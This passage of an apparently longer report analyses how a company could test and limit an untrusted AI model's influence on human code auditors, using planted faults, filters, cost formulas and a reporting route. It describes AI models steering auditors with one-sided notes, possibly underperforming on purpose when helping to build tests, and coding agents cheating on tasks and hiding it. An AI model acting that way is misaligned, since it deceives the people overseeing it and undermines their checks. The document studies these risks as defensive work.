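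The effect may be weaker when people read code for 40 minutes than when they glance at a picture. But a test in which half the changes are faulty is likely to make auditors look more vigilant than they are. Suppose ten of our company's 2,000 weekly changes are harmful, or one in 200. Even twelve planted faults among 120 audits would make faults about twenty times as common as that.

Airports use this effect deliberately. Their *threat image projection* systems insert pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this exposes officers to threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. If planted faults stay in the audit queue permanently, the extra vigilance they produce no longer distorts the test, because it becomes part of how auditors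 normally work.

Laboratory evidence suggests that planted targets help people find rare ones. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. In one version of the task, some students also saw 50 extra displays that each contained a T, which the computer pointed out after they answered. They found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms.

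But the students mostly got better at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. When they searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. A company that plants only billing errors may therefore get auditors who are better at finding only billing errors. Planting errors may also lead auditors to raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also made them report more targets that weren't there.

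Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to people's impression that targets were more common, not to the feedback itself. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people missed more rare targets when they learned the right answer after every item, possibly because this taught them how rare the targets were. Auditors should hear about the planted faults they missed, but repeated confirmation that ordinary changes were fine could make them less careful.

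Companies already run a similar test when they send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate attempts to steal passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tracked how more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation responded to ten such emails over eight months. Staff who received training after falling for an email had a failure rate on later tests only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained staff. Failure rates varied far more between emails, from about 2% to about 31%.

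If an audit test uses a single one-sided message, the same auditors could look almost immune to influence or very gullible, depending on the message. The company should use many different messages and report the range of results as well as the average. It also shouldn't expect that giving auditors a short lesson after each failure will solve the problem.

### What the company owes its auditors

These tests involve deceiving people at work. Akbulut and colleagues also deceived their participants, telling some that they were trying out an investment platform and others that a civic organisation was a partner in the research. The funds, supplements and organisations were all fictitious. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the studies. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read a text explaining the deception, then had to take a quiz to show they had understood.

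Auditors need at least as much protection, because they can't leave a test as easily as an online volunteer can, and a bad result could hurt their careers. The company can ask for consent in advance without revealing the details, as the researchers did with the fingerprint experts. For example, it might tell auditors that over the next 12 months it will plant some changes and make some notes deliberately one-sided. Auditors should be able to decline without explaining why.

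This warning will probably make auditors more suspicious than usual, so the test may understate the model's influence. If planted cases become a permanent part of the work, auditors will always be working under the warning, and the results will reflect how they normally behave. A company that runs a single short test has to accept some distortion, because the alternative is to deceive its staff without their agreement.

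Debriefing auditors is fair to them and also protects the quality of later audits. A one-sided message may have convinced an auditor that a certain weakness is harmless, and the auditor could carry that belief into real work. Waiting six months to correct it would be irresponsible, but explaining each case straight after the verdict would help auditors learn to recognise planted cases. A reasonable compromise is to tell them at the end of each week which changes were planted and what was wrong with them.

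Managers should see only team totals, not individual results. The American airport programme that Becker and colleagues describe does judge individuals, and officers must take remedial training if their monthly detection rate falls below a set standard. But one planted fault a week gives far too few results to judge an individual auditor. Someone who missed two in a month might be careless or might have had two difficult cases. If auditors suspect that the test will affect their pay, they also have good reason to reject anything doubtful, and the results will reflect their fear of the test rather than their usual judgment.

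A carelessly designed test can also damage trust long after it ends. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent employees a fake email about a holiday bonus, then told those who responded that they had failed a phishing test. It later apologised. An audit test should never involve promises or threats about an auditor's own job, and the people running it should ask some auditors beforehand what they would consider unfair.

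Some signs that the test itself has gone wrong are easy to see. Auditors may catch nearly all the planted faults while customers keep finding real ones, which suggests that the planted cases are recognisable. Auditors may also ask colleagues whether a change is "a real one" before starting on it. They may reject more and more sound changes as the test goes on, or stop reporting their own mistakes.

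### Whether the result holds for a more persuasive model

These tests measure how auditors respond to the current model's messages, and next year's model may write more persuasive ones. The company should therefore repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, even if the new one is no larger. The UK's AI Security Institute compared 19 models in experiments with more than 76,000 people, and found that how developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. A routine update could therefore change how persuasive a model is as much as a new generation would.

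A finding that auditors can be swayed holds for longer than a finding that they can't. If today's messages can persuade auditors to accept faulty changes, more persuasive ones probably can too, so the company can tighten its restrictions without waiting for a stronger model.

The company can also estimate how well the filter would work against a more persuasive model by testing messages of increasing strength. It could start with neutral notes, continue with one-sided ones and finish with those that swayed the most people in a small pilot. Suppose that without the filter, acceptance of faulty changes climbs from 20% to 60% and then 75%. If it climbs from 20% to 35% and then 50% with the filter, the filter is blocking only part of a growing effect, and a stronger model would probably push the figure higher. If it stays near 25% throughout, the company has some reason to hope that the filter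 will work on the next model too, but it can't be sure, because that model may write messages unlike any in the test.

The untrusted model may also perform below its ability when it helps prepare such a test, so the company should have other models and skilled people write some of the strongest messages.

The results for auditors who see no message are the least likely to go out of date, because even a more persuasive model can't present arguments to someone who reads only the code, without its comments. The model may write code that is harder to audit, but measuring that separate problem would require faults that are harder to find in the planted cases without notes.

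## Weighing the usefulness lost against the influence blocked

A restriction that stops auditors from accepting harmful changes will usually make them reject some sound ones too, and it often takes up their time. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the model tries to mislead them and on how the harm from accepting a bad change compares with the loss from rejecting a sound one.

### The break-even point

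The calculation needs six quantities:

- *p* is the share of decisions in which the model tries to steer the auditor to the wrong verdict.
- *L* is the loss when it succeeds.
- *C* is the loss when an auditor rejects good advice, such as honest advice to accept a sound change.
- *a* is how far the restriction lowers the success rate of steering.
- *b* is how far it lowers the success rate of good advice.
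- *T* is the cost of the extra time per audit.

On average, the restriction saves *p* × *a* × *L* per decision and costs (1 − *p*) × *b* × *C* + *T*. If it takes no extra time, it pays when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (*b* / *a*) × (*C* / *L*).

The warden in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment lowered the success rate of misleading advice by 35.0 percentage points and that of honest advice by 8.6. Since 0.086 / 0.350 = 0.246, a warden that worked equally well for auditors would pay when

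*p* / (1 − *p*) > 0.246 × *C* / *L*.

If a steered decision does as much harm as rejecting good advice, the warden is worth having only if the model tries to steer more than about 20% of decisions. If a steered decision does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.25%. At 1,000 times, it is 0.025%, or one decision in 4,000.

Suppose ten of the imaginary company's 2,000 weekly changes are harmful and come with misleading notes, so that *p* is 0.5%. The warden is then worth using if accepting a harmful change does at least 49 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If a wrong rejection wastes four hours, the harmful change would have to waste about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. Charging thousands of customers twice would easily do that much harm, but a wrong colour on a settings page would not.

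The company doesn't actually know *p*, but it can work out how low *p* would have to be for the restriction to be a waste, and then check whether it has evidence that *p* is that low. For changes where *L* is 1,000 times *C*, that evidence would be about 12,000 audits in a row with no attempts at steering. Its 12 auditors would take 100 weeks to do that many, and they would have to recognise every attempt. So the company can hardly ever show that a restriction like this is unnecessary for its most dangerous changes.

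### What the extra time costs

With time included, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*b* × *C* + *T*) / (*a* × *L* + *b* × *C*).

If *C* is four hours, *L* is 400 hours and the warden adds ten minutes to each audit, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 0.36%. This small increase assumes that the company can buy more of its auditors' time. If it can't, the ten minutes come out of other audits. Whatever *p* and *L* are, a restriction that lengthens audits from 48 minutes to 58 then has to raise the share of harmful changes that auditors recognise by about a fifth, such as from 40% to a little over 48%, for them to catch as many as before.

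Recent evidence suggests reviewers have little time to spare. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of code changes was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

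The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. After He and colleagues adjusted for change size, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month.

An auditor under that kind of pressure may not spend the extra ten minutes. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers found review more draining than before AI-assisted coding, and 24% disagreed. A company that adds a step to every audit should check whether auditors start giving verdicts without reasons, which may mean the new step is replacing some of their reading.

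He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that reversed earlier ones, so the thinner review did no obvious harm. This finding is less reassuring for a company with an untrusted model, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it.

### How much the warden figures settle

The 0.246 figure is imprecise because it comes from only 120 lay people. If half of them had a warden, each success rate is based on about 120 decisions, two per person, which gives a rough 95% range of 23 to 47 points for the drop in steering. If about 80% of people without a warden followed honest advice, the range for the drop in good advice runs from slightly below zero to 19 points. The warden may therefore have caused no drop in good advice, or a drop more than twice as large as the one measured.

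| Figures used | *b* / *a* | Threshold if *L* = *C* | If *L* = 100 × *C* | If *L* = 1,000 × *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 0.25 | 20% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| Hiring task | at least 0.45 | 31% | 0.45% | 0.045% |
| Simulated participants | 0.66 | 40% | 0.66% | 0.066% |
| Unfavourable end of both ranges | 0.84 | 46% | 0.83% | 0.084% |

The ratio is higher for the hiring task because steering fell by only 19 points there, while good advice fell by more than the average of 8.6 points.

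For the most damaging changes, these estimates differ by a factor of about three. The loss from a bad change can easily vary by a factor of 1,000, so the company will learn more from sorting its changes by the damage they could do than from refining the ratio. The bigger worry is that a warden may miss omissions altogether. In that case *a* is close to zero, and the restriction reduces usefulness without any benefit.

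Only tests on the company's own auditors can settle that. The loss of usefulness is harder to detect than the reduction in influence because it is a smaller change. Detecting a fall from 80% to 71.4% in how often auditors accept good advice takes about 390 decisions in each condition, compared with 28 for a fall in steering from 65% to 30%. But almost all the changes in the ordinary queue are sound, so the company can measure the loss of usefulness without planting sound changes. If it randomly applied the restriction to half of its 120 weekly audits, it would have 390 decisions in each condition after about seven weeks. It would need somewhat longer than that because the same 12 people make all the decisions.

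### Why two reductions don't simply multiply

A company with several restrictions will want to know what they achieve together. Limits on length and speed removed about 30% of the AI's persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and the warden cut the success of misleading advice by 54%. Purely as an illustration, suppose both figures applied to the same auditors. If the two restrictions worked independently, the remaining influence would be

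0.70 × 0.465 ≈ 33%.

But the length limit and the warden may block the same influence. The long lists of claims that the limit removes could be exactly what the warden would have warned about. If the two overlap completely, the length limit adds nothing and 46% of the influence remains. Adding it to the warden could therefore remove 13 percentage points of the original influence or none, and the same amount of usefulness would be lost in both cases.

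The true figure could be outside that range. A shorter note gives the warden less to examine, so the warden might miss more. Or auditors might have more time to act on the warden's advice, and the two restrictions would then block more influence than if they worked independently. The two percentages also measure different things, since one is a shift in political attitudes and the other is a change in how often people made a particular choice. A company that plans to use two restrictions together should test the combination as a single condition.

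### Three packages for the imaginary company

Suppose our company is choosing between three packages of restrictions. In all three, it assigns auditors at random and hides the auditors' names from the agents, since this has very little downside. Every number in the table is an assumption, which the company would replace with its own test results.

| Package | What the auditor sees | Harmful changes recognised | Sound changes rejected | Minutes per audit |
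|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Code and note together, with replies from the agent | 40% | 5% | 48 |
| Light | Code first, then the agent's full note after a recorded verdict | 55% | 6% | 50 |
| Medium | Code first, then a filtered form; a trusted model answers questions | 70% | 8% | 54 |
| Strict | The task, the code without comments and the test results | 80% | 12% | 64 |

Suppose also that 0.5% of changes are harmful and that each wrong rejection wastes four hours. Over 1,000 audits, moving from medium to strict restriction stops 0.5 more harmful changes on average. Auditors also reject about 40 more sound changes, which wastes 159 hours, and spend 167 more hours auditing. Strict restriction is therefore worth the extra 326 hours only if a harmful change would do damage equivalent to more than about 650 hours of work, or four months for one person. By the same calculation, light restriction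 is better than none when that damage exceeds about 100 hours, and medium is better than light when it exceeds about 200.

These thresholds depend heavily on *p*. If harmful changes were ten times rarer, strict would be worthwhile only for damage equivalent to at least about 6,500 hours of work, or more than three years. A leak of customers' bank details could still do more damage than that, but most billing errors wouldn't.

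The calculation also assumes that the company can pay for more auditing. If it instead has only 12 auditors, each working eight hours a week, the number of audits falls from 120 without restrictions to 115 with the light package, 107 with medium and 90 with strict. Over 100 weeks of random audits, the auditors would catch 24 harmful changes without restrictions, 32 with light, 37 with medium and 36 with strict. The strict package catches the most harmful changes per audit, but using it for every audit would catch slightly fewer in total than using medium.

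It makes more sense to reserve strict audits for changes the company would audit anyway because of the damage they could do. If there are 20 of those a week, the auditors still have time for 83 medium audits of other changes. The 20 might include changes to payments, customers' personal data, access rights and the systems that record what the agents do. Changes also belong there if their effects are hard to undo or their faults might go unnoticed for months. A fault that the company would spot within the hour and reverse in five minutes has a low *L*, even in an important system.

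Strict audits also require work that people can judge without the model's account of it. People can't judge a written data analysis this way. If an important decision depends on one, the company could have someone analyse the data independently, though this may take far more than 16 extra minutes.

### Whether auditors need the model's explanations

One objection to strict audits is that auditors may not catch errors unless the model explains its work. A capable model may produce code that nobody on the audit team could have written, and auditors who can't follow the code can't find its faults. In Newman and colleagues' survey, which offers some support for this objection, a third of developers spent extra time understanding poorly explained changes in at least half of their reviews. More of them said this had become more common since AI-assisted coding (42%) than said it had become less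 common (25%).

The problem seems to be a shortage of people who understand the code, though, rather than a shortage of text. In the same survey, 47% said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said more often. But 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. A longer note from the agent wouldn't give these reviewers a person who understood the code.

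Experiments outside programming suggest that the evidence behind an explanation may be more useful than the explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI system's verdict on a factual claim. They found the underlying documents most useful, whether the AI was right or wrong. They consulted the documents less often when they also got a written explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed flawed. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, quotations alone were safer than full explanations and verdicts.

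Others argue that some decisions are so dangerous that almost any loss of usefulness is acceptable. The break-even formula supports them only if the restriction makes steering less successful, in which case the threshold falls towards zero as *L* grows. If auditors catch fewer harmful changes without the explanations, *a* is negative, and a larger *L* makes the restriction worse. The size of a possible catastrophe therefore can't settle this disagreement without evidence on whether auditors recognise more planted faults with the model's explanations or without them. The answer may differ between a ten-line fix and a redesign of the payment system.

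A company can also avoid some of these dilemmas by refusing work that people can't follow. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of developers found changes too large in at least half of their reviews, and 60% said this had become more common. Our company could have its auditors send back any change they can't understand from the code and the task, and ask for it in smaller pieces. This takes more of the agents' time, which is much cheaper than the auditors'. It won't help with code that is difficult even in small pieces. For that code, the company may have to accept either the explanation or a weaker model's simpler solution.

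### When the model reports a real problem

Restrictions can also block warnings that people need. While fixing the double charges, an agent might discover that the billing system has been overcharging customers for a year, or that the task is impossible as written. If the company lets through only a few fixed fields, people may never find out.

Agents seem to disclose much less when nobody asks them. *Truthgate* (2026) describes coding agents that cheated on tasks they couldn't complete honestly. Without a final turn to report on their work, two Claude models mentioned none of their 52 cheats. The final reports were highly informative and took little effort to obtain. But the request for them invited agents to mention anything people should know, and *Truthgate* cautions that agents may reveal less if nobody prompts them or if they want to please the reader.

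Giving agents a way to ask for help may also prevent some bad behaviour. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises results from ImpossibleBench, a test that gives agents tasks with conflicting requirements. On tasks in large codebases, an instruction to stop and report conflicts reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%, but letting the model ask for human intervention reduced cheating to 9%. The paper also describes an experiment with eight models in which a reporting procedure reduced cheating from 23.6% to 15.0%. Adding a policy against cheating reduced it further to 5.3%, with no detectable loss in completed tasks.

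The calculation should also include the warnings that strict audits lose. Suppose agents have a genuine warning about one change in 500, each warning is worth 100 hours, and the medium package passes these warnings on while the strict package blocks them. Strict audits would then be worthwhile only if a harmful change did more than about 1,050 hours of damage, up from 650. If a separate reporting route recovered nine in ten of the warnings, the threshold would fall to about 690 hours.

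Even without any restrictions, our company would miss most of these warnings. On the same assumption, the agents have four warnings to give each week, but auditors read only 6% of the notes, so they would see about one a month. A reporting route that covered all 2,000 changes could recover far more warnings than strict audits would lose.

It could work like this:

1. An agent can file a report at any time, and the company asks for one at the end of every task. The form has room for what is wrong, where it is and how to check it.
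2. The report goes to an engineer who isn't auditing that agent's work.
3. The engineer tries to reproduce the problem before reading any further explanation.
4. A report can delay a change or start an investigation. It can never get a change accepted, relax a check or give an agent wider access.

The last rule limits what an untrusted model could gain from the route. A false report can still waste an engineer's time or delay good work, but it can't persuade anybody to let a harmful change through. The auditor doesn't see the report before giving a verdict, and if the engineer confirms the problem, the auditor gets the engineer's finding instead of the report.

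Developers may be able to make such reports more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a second report after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. In training, OpenAI rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission never reduced the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases, mostly because it was confused. OpenAI calls this a proof of concept, and a model working against a company might not be as candid, so an empty form should never count in a change's favour.

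Several signs would suggest that the reporting route isn't working. Engineers may be unable to reproduce most of the problems, or the reports may concentrate on the checks that limit the agents. A sudden rise in reports just before an important release is also worth investigating, since it could leave the engineers too busy to examine anything else. If the reports stop while customers keep finding faults, the company should plant a few obvious problems in the agents' tasks and see whether the agents report them.
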